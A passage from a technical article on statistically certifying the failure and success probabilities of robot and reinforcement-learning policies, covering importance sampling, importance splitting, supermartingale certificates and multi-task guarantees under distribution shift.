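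Using six distributions instead of three raised the error to 30.9%. Gao and Karniadakis reduced it to 8.4% by adding a heavy-tailed distribution, which scatters some samples far from the known failures, and by automatically removing unneeded parts of the mixture. The spread between repetitions rose to 15.2%, which reflects the remaining uncertainty more accurately. These changes make missing a failure region less likely, but they do not bound the probability of missing one.

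### A walking robot that fails once in 2,800 runs

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to test a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, in simulation. The robot must cross terrain with bumps and hollows. It fails if it falls over, hits something hard with its body or a thigh, gets stuck or runs out of time.

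At each step, there are 10,000 possible combinations of position, radius and height for the next bump or hollow. A small neural network, trained on earlier rollouts, scores how dangerous each combination would be in the robot's current situation. If the highest score is above 0.3, the test normally draws from a mixture that is 99% proportional to the scores and 1% uniform. Otherwise, every combination is equally likely. The weight of a rollout is the product of the weights of its steps.

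The estimated failure probability was 3.58 × 10⁻⁴, from 119,990 rollouts. At this rate, He and colleagues point out, plain sampling produces one failure in about 2,800 rollouts and needs about 280,000 to produce 100. In 119,990 plain rollouts, the policy would have failed about 43 times, for a relative standard error of 15%. Under the proposal it failed at least 681 times, since an improved version of the system avoided 681 of its failures in matched rollouts. The improved version had an estimated failure probability of 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, still too high for one of the ten subtasks in the example above.

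A few rollouts with large weights can dominate the sum, so observing more failures doesn't always make the estimate more precise. The same study tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, using 50 trials chosen by importance sampling. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 12.4. The estimated failure rate for the original policy was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%.

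These intervals come from the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded trials and so can't account for a kind of failure that never occurred in them. The study also uses one risk model to choose training data, decide when a specialist policy takes over, and choose the test conditions. This saves work, but if the model underestimates the risk of some type of terrain, the policy gets little practice on it and the test rarely includes it. The 1% of uniform draws keeps every terrain possible, but a single step can then have a weight of up to 100. These weights multiply over as many as 30 steps, so there is no practical limit on how much one unseen failure could have changed the estimate.

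### A guarantee for weighted samples

A finite-sample guarantee requires a limit on the importance weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, obtain one with a defensive mixture. They draw a share s of the starting states from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the rest from the nominal distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − s). If half the samples come from each distribution, W is 2.

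Let z̄ be the weighted estimate from n rollouts and v the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. With confidence of at least 1 − α,

q ≤ z̄ + √(2v × ln(2/α)/n) + 7W × ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

The first margin shrinks when the proposal is well chosen, because the weighted outcomes then vary less. The second margin is needed because the tester estimates the variance from the data. The formula is an empirical Bernstein inequality, and it holds for any sample size and any proposal, as long as the tester fixes the proposal before drawing the samples.

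One test case was a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a height range. Its true failure probability, estimated from 100 million plain samples, was about 0.0137. With a million rollouts and an allowed error of one in a million, the new bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the binomial bound from plain sampling. The aimed distribution missed some of the failures, but the guarantee doesn't depend on finding them all. In the other test case, a car had to brake behind another car, with a true failure probability of 0.00845. The new bound again approached the true value faster than the binomial bound.

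When a subtask fails about 1% of the time, a million rollouts contain thousands of failures, so there is a lot of variance to reduce, but there is little when a subtask hardly ever fails. At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound alone is about 8.6 × W/n, which is nearly three times the 3/n from the rule of three when W = 1. A plain test is therefore the better choice for a tester who expects no failures.

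A sharper inequality could reduce the 8.6, but not below 3. Suppose half the samples come from the aimed distribution, and all the failures lie in a region it never reaches, which has a nominal probability of 0.001. Only about 1,500 of 3,000 rollouts can then reach this region, and there is a 22% chance that they all miss it, compared with 5% for a plain test of 3,000 rollouts. So a guarantee that holds regardless of where the failures lie needs at least as many flawless rollouts as plain sampling.

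Importance sampling can still help if the policy fails often enough to measure. If a policy's true q is 0.0005, a plain test needs about 31,400 rollouts to have a 95% chance of showing that q is below 0.001. With the formula above, about 21,000 are enough if the aimed distribution covers the failures exactly. This saves about a third of the rollouts, far less than the factor of more than 500 in the wet-floor example, which assumed that dry floors were safe.

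### Importance splitting

The second technique leaves the conditions unchanged and divides the path to failure into levels. For a walking robot, the levels might be increasing angles of tilt. The tester runs a fixed number of rollouts from the entry states and saves the complete simulator state whenever a rollout first reaches level 1. The next batch starts from these saved states, and the tester records how many rollouts reach level 2. This continues until the last level, which is failure. The failure probability is the product of the fractions that advance at each level.

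Suppose there are four levels and one rollout in ten advances at each, so that q = 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling needs a million rollouts for a relative standard error of 10%. Splitting needs 3,600 per level, or 14,400 in total, most of them partial. This assumes that all states at a level are equally likely to lead to failure.

The simulator must be able to save and restore its state, which rules out hardware. The rollout must also include randomness, because if the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, every restart from a saved state ends the same way.

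The product is correct on average for any choice of levels, but a poor choice can make a single result useless. With too few levels, most runs end before reaching the target, and with too many, the simulation becomes slow (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026, *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*). The function that measures closeness to failure matters even more. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) models a system of four repairable components that breaks down only if they fail in a certain order. The timing of failures and repairs determines whether this can happen. About 318 million plain runs, which took 30 hours, gave an estimated breakdown probability of about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷.

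They then gave each method 50,000 runs. Splitting with a function that ignored the timers never reached the breakdown and gave an estimate of 0 ± 0. In its best setting, a function that took the timers into account gave 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ ± 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, an interval that includes the reference value. The model was designed to show the advantage of this second function, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often ordinary functions fail. But it does show that splitting can produce a zero-width interval when the levels don't guide runs toward the breakdown, and that this interval is as misleading as a zero-width Wald interval.

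The estimate can also be too high. In a fixed half hour of computing time, Dengler and colleagues completed fewer than half as many runs with a function that had too many levels as with the best function. With too many levels, their estimate was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ ± 0.46 × 10⁻⁶, an interval entirely above the reference value.

All these intervals use a normal approximation, so their coverage is not guaranteed at a finite sample size. Multiplying Clopper-Pearson bounds computed at each level would not fix this, because the rollouts at later levels may all descend from a handful of early ones and so are not independent trials. The same problem arises with 300 rollouts from ten entry states. If those few early rollouts all approached failure in the same way, the estimate omits all other ways of failing, and the repeated later rollouts make it look precise.

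### A proof instead of a count

In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train each subtask policy together with a certificate, a function that proves a lower bound on the policy's success probability. A subtask succeeds if the system reaches a target region without entering an unsafe one. The bound does not depend on rare failures appearing in a sample.

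The certificate V assigns a number to every state and has to meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every entry state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is a number greater than 1.
- In any state outside the target where V is at most λ, the average value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least a fixed amount.

V is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average, like a gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game. The inequality that limits wealth in the betting tests therefore applies to V too. Since V starts at 1 or less, the chance that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. If V never reaches λ, the system stays out of the unsafe region and must eventually reach the target, because V can't keep falling forever without becoming negative. The success probability is therefore at least 1 − 1/λ, or 0.99 for λ =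 100.

Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound. The system moves only a limited distance in each step, so V takes at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ. If the average value of V shrinks by a factor γ per step, the success probability is at least 1 − γ^N/λ. With λ = 100, γ = 0.99 and N = 200, this bound is 0.9987.

The certificate is a neural network, and a verification program checks it on a grid of states. To cover the states between grid points, the program requires V to fall by an extra margin, which depends on how quickly V, the policy and the system's motion can change from one point to the next. If the check fails at a state, that state goes back into the training data and the loop repeats.

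The resulting bound holds from every entry state, as Theorem 1 of the labyrinth study requires, whereas rollouts from random starts estimate only the average over those starts. It also uses none of the error budget α, because unlucky data can't make it wrong. A team could certify some subtasks this way and divide all of α among the others.

In the experiment, an agent had to get from one corner room of a square, nine-room building to the opposite one without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed every step. The method found no guarantee for a single policy covering the whole task. With the task divided into passages between rooms, the method found lower bounds of 57.7% to 75.1% on the probability of success for nine passages. The best route uses three of them, with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, and the guarantee for the whole task is 33.0%.

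In the plotted runs of these three policies, the agent never touched a wall, so 33% is probably far below the true success probability. The method doesn't guarantee a tight bound. Even for the best passage, the proven upper bound on the failure probability is about 25%, roughly 2,500 times the 1 in 10,000 allowed in the ten-subtask example.

For some passages, verification did not succeed within the four-hour limit. The simplest route leads through the bottom right room, but the method proved bounds only for two ways into this room and none for a way out. Verification may fail because the policy is bad, because the grid was too coarse, or because training found no suitable certificate in time, and the result does not show which. The planner must therefore treat such a passage as unavailable, even if rollouts suggest that it works well.

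The guarantee also sets no time limit for reaching the target, so a subtask that must end within a certain number of steps needs an additional argument.

The most restrictive requirement is a known model of the system. The verification program needs the equations of motion, the probability distribution of the noise, the largest possible step and a limit on how sharply the motion can respond to a small change in state or action. These are easy to state for a point moving through nine rooms but much harder to obtain for a walking robot, because the forces on it change abruptly when its feet strike the ground. A policy that acts on camera images would also need a model of what the camera sees. Rollouts need only a working simulator. The proven bound, like a bound from simulated rollouts, applies only to the model.

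## Extending the claim to task variants that were not tested

A bound from rollouts or from a proof applies only to the version of the subtask that the tester examined. In use, the policy may encounter other room layouts, slipperier floors or differently worded instructions. A tester can sample some of these variants and run the policy on each. The success probability on each sampled variant is still uncertain because the number of rollouts is finite, and the sampled variants may be easier than the rest.

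More rollouts per variant do not remove the uncertainty about variants that nobody sampled. If a policy meets its requirement on all ten sampled variants, as many as 26% of all variants may still fall short at 95% confidence, even if the tester knows the ten success probabilities exactly.

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) gives guarantees for unseen tasks but assumes that performance on each sampled task is known exactly. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* removes this assumption. Its certificate has the form "with 99% confidence, the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time on at least 94% of variants".

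### The certificate step by step

The paper calls each variant a task. Its symbols translate as follows:

| Paper | Here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| n | N | Number of sampled variants |
| m | n | Rollouts per variant |
| B | r | Required success probability |
| J̃ | L_i | Lower confidence bound for variant i |
| β | α_i | Allowed error of each L_i |
| δ | α | Allowed error of the whole certificate |
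| k(B) | b | Number of variants whose L_i is below r |
| ε | ε | Upper bound on the share of all variants that fall short of r |

The paper also uses K, the number of bounds that must be correct. K is easier to follow in terms of g, the number of false bounds the tester allows for, where K = N − b − g.

1. Fix the policy, r, α and α_i. Draw N variants independently from the distribution of variants expected in use, leaving out any that served for training.
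2. Run the policy n times on each variant and compute its Clopper-Pearson bound L_i with error α_i.
3. Count the b variants whose bound is below r.
4. Choose g and compute the chance that more than g of the other N − b bounds are false.
5. Solve for ε:

Σ C(N, j) × ε^j × (1 − ε)^(N − j) = α/(N + 1) − P(more than g false bounds), where j runs from 0 to b + g.

The left-hand side is the chance of drawing at most b + g inadequate variants if a share ε of all variants is inadequate. The equation therefore gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound in which variants take the place of rollouts, with g extra failures added as a precaution. Dividing α by N + 1 lets the tester try every g afterwards and keep the best result.

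Suppose N = 250, α = 1% and α_i = 1 in 10,000, and every L_i reaches r. The chance that all 250 bounds are correct may be as low as 97.5%, which is too low for a 99% certificate. But the chance that more than two are false is only about 2.5 in a million. Allowing for two false bounds gives ε = 5.9%, so at least 94.1% of variants meet the requirement. If ten of the bounds are below r, the certified share drops to 87.6%.

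The right-hand side has to be positive, so the chance of more than g false bounds must be below α/(N + 1). The paper's appendix gives the limit as α, which is too lenient for its own formula.

In the paper's experiments, setting α_i near α/N (β near δ/n in its notation) gave nearly the best certificates. At this setting, the expected number of false bounds is at most α, so g can stay at one or two. The high confidence again lowers L_i only slightly, from 0.997 at 95% to 0.991 at 99.99% after 1,000 rollouts without a failure. The tester has to choose α_i before seeing the rollouts.

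### Five steps on a slippery floor

The paper illustrates the certificate with a robot that must take five steps to the right. At each step it slips with probability s, which ends the run, so its success probability is (1 − s)^5. Each floor has its own s, drawn from a distribution that the tester doesn't know. With 250 floors and 1,000 rollouts on each, the certified share at 99% confidence stayed just below the true share.

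For r = 0.9, a floor is adequate if s is at most about 2.1%. With α_i = 1 in 10,000, L_i reaches 0.9 only if at least 934 of the 1,000 rollouts succeed. With α_i = 5%, 916 successes are enough.

| Slip probability | Success probability | Chance of at least 934 successes | Chance of at least 916 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.951 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 0.927 | 22% | 92% |
| 2% | 0.904 | under 0.1% | 11% |
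| 3% | 0.859 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Only the last of these floors is inadequate, but two of them usually fail the stricter test. This raises b and lowers the certified share, but the certificate remains valid.

### Ordinary confidence is enough for each variant

A more direct argument gives a stronger certificate with weaker bounds. If the policy is inadequate on a variant, L_i reaches r with a chance of at most α_i. With α_i = 5%, the test therefore catches at least 95% of the inadequate variants in the long run. The share of all variants that fail the test is then at least 0.95 times the share that is inadequate. The tester can put a Clopper-Pearson upper bound U on the share that fails, using b failures in N trials and the full α, and divide by 0.95:

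ε = U/(1 − α_i).

With no failed tests among 250 variants, U is 1.83% and ε is 1.92%, so at least 98.1% of variants meet the requirement. With ten failed tests, that minimum is 91.7%. This calculation doesn't require guessing how many bounds are false, because the probability that a variant passes already includes false passes. The theorem is less precise because it treats false passes separately and divides α by N + 1.

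The table compares the highest share that each method can certify at 99% confidence, reached when every variant passes.

| Variants | Theorem, α_i = 1 in 10,000 | Direct count, α_i = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.9% | 90.7% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| 200 | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| 250 | 94.1% | 98.1% |

The confidence level required for each estimate thus depends on how the tester combines the estimates. The tester must split the error budget among the bounds when multiplying them along a route, but not when counting the variants that pass. For counting, 95% confidence per variant is therefore enough, whether there are 50 variants or 5,000.

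The count also works for a whole route of subtasks. Suppose the tester wants a route to succeed at least 95% of the time in most buildings. The test that requires 59 flawless full runs would be too short, because 45% of the buildings where the route succeeds 99% of the time would fail it and raise b. If the test instead uses 300 runs and allows up to eight failures, a building with that 99% success rate passes more than 99% of the time. Testing 250 buildings this way takes 75,000 full runs, which is practical only in simulation.

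Both methods require a single r fixed in advance. The paper plots the certified share against every possible r, but the stated confidence applies to each point on the curve separately. Picking the most attractive point after seeing the curve therefore causes the same problem as picking the best checkpoint.

### Bridges, bodies and temporal-logic instructions

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* tested its certificate in four simulated environments, always with α_i = 1 in 10,000 and α = 1%.

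| Environment | What varies | Measure | Variants and rollouts per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeWorld, a small grid | Slipperiness of two bridges | Reaching the goal | 200 × 1,000 |
| Cheetah and Walker, simulated running and walking bodies | Mass and body size | Total reward, 0 to 1,000 | 50 × 100, 100 × 300, 200 × 1,000 |
| Zones, a robot among coloured areas | Instruction and placement of the areas | Carrying out the instruction | 50 × 100, 100 × 300, 200 × 1,000 |

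The instructions in Zones are formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. One formula tells the robot to avoid green and yellow until it reaches purple, and then to avoid blue until it reaches green. A single policy takes the formula as input and acts on it, so a new variant here can be an instruction that the policy has never received.

The reference for each environment was a set of 10 million trajectories. The certified shares, averaged over ten repetitions, stayed below the reference shares and mostly followed them closely. In BridgeWorld, the certificate correctly favoured the policy that takes the longer route across the less slippery bridge.

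These results show that the certificates are informative, but they hardly test the 99% confidence level. A method that gave a false certificate one time in 20 would still have a 60% chance of giving none in ten repetitions. The sample sizes also limit the share of variants that can be certified. With 50 variants, the theorem can't certify a share above 80%, even if the policy meets the requirement everywhere.

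For Cheetah and Walker, the certificate concerns a variant's average reward rather than its success probability, so the paper used other bounds instead of Clopper-Pearson. An empirical Bernstein bound tended to work best with many rollouts.

### Modelling the variants instead

An earlier paper, *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024), makes the same kind of claim by learning a model of each variant. It estimates every unknown transition probability from sampled runs, puts an interval around each estimate, and computes how well the policy does if all the probabilities take their worst values within these intervals. Its theorem already allows for a few false bounds, and the later paper builds its proof on that theorem.

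Most of the benchmarks used 600 sampled variants, half for training and half for verification, with up to a million runs on each. In one benchmark, a drone had to reach a target in changing weather. Its success probability on the worst verification variant was 0.7110, and the certified value was 0.7100. With 99% confidence, its success probability would fall below the certified value on at most 2.7% of unseen variants. The measured share was 0.3%. A user can exclude the worst few verification variants to certify a higher value, but excluding ten of the 300 raises the 2.7% bound to 7.5%.

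Schnitzer and colleagues divide the allowed error among all unknown transitions, so larger models, such as the drone model with its 86,912 transitions, have wider intervals. They also use the Wilson interval with continuity correction, which Budde and colleagues classify as unsound. The later study compared this interval method with bounds computed directly from rollouts, using equal numbers of variants and rollouts in BridgeWorld. The direct bounds were tighter, and the difference grew on a larger grid. The interval method also needs a finite set of states and knowledge of which transitions are possible, and a typical robot simulator provides neither.

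### Sustained performance and a single run

Suppose one warehouse robot succeeds 95% of the time in every warehouse, while another always succeeds in 95% of warehouses and always fails in the rest. Both have a 95% chance of success on a single run in a randomly chosen warehouse. But for an owner who will run the robot every day, with r = 0.9, the first robot is adequate in every warehouse and the second is useless in one out of 20.

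The certificate describes sustained performance on a new variant, which is what this owner needs. It also implies the weaker claim that, if at least 98.1% of variants have a success probability of at least 0.9, a single run on a new variant succeeds with probability at least 0.981 × 0.9, or about 0.88.

A direct test of the single-run claim draws a new variant for every rollout. If all 250 rollouts succeed, the chance of success on the next variant is at least 0.982 at 99% confidence. Rollouts on the same variant are clustered, as are rollouts from the same entry state, so 1,000 rollouts on each of 250 variants don't count as 250,000 independent trials. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) describes the same problem with repeated measurements on people, since measurements on one person are not interchangeable with a measurement on someone new.

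*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a single-run claim can use only one rollout per variant, which is slightly too strict. Even with repeated rollouts, the success rates on different variants are independent numbers between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality or a betting method can bound their mean. But for a fixed total number of rollouts, running each one on a different variant gives the most precise estimate of that mean. Claims about sustained performance do require repeats, because a single success is little evidence of how often the policy would succeed on that variant.

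*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that repair software on new variants of each task. A program rewrites each code repository in 20 random ways that leave its behaviour unchanged, and the agent attempts the repair once on each version. The agent also makes 20 attempts on the original, to separate run-to-run variation from the effect of the rewriting. The average success rate fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, with most of the effect in a small set of repositories.

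### Variants from a different distribution

The certificate covers new variants only if they come from the same distribution as the tested ones. It allows the policy to fail every time on a small share of variants, and a customer or adversary who chooses the variant can pick one of those. In the five-step example, the robot succeeds only 59% of the time on a floor with a 10% slip probability, however rare such floors were in the sample.

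Robot benchmarks show how much a shift can matter. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, tested a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of runs on the standard tasks of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Without further training, it succeeded on 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions, with one run on each. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for another policy on the same kinds of change:

| Condition | Policy in *RoboSeed* | *ΔWAM* |
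|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| Different starting position of the robot | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Different layout of objects | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| Different camera position | 65.7% | 60.9% |

The two policies are almost equally good on the standard tasks, but a new starting position lowers the success rate of one much more, and a new layout lowers that of the other more. Results on the standard tasks therefore don't predict which changes a policy can handle. The 80.03% also depends on how many variants of each kind the benchmark contains. If every change in use were a new camera or starting position, the first policy would succeed only about 63% of the time.

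A tester can still make a claim if they can bound how much the distribution of variants differs between testing and use. If no kind of variant is more than three times as common in use as in the test, the share of inadequate variants can at most triple, for example from 1.9% to 5.8%. This bound does not cover kinds of variant absent from the test distribution. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) instead bounds the distance between the two distributions and calculates how much the shift can reduce performance. Its computable certificates are for linear systems with unchanging dynamics, which excludes most learned robot policies.

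If the new condition is known in advance, the simplest approach is to test it directly. GS and colleagues did this for noise, and their certificates cover only the noise levels they tested, not those in between. For a single new floor and r = 0.9, 29 rollouts without a failure are enough at 95% confidence, far fewer than sampling many floors would take.
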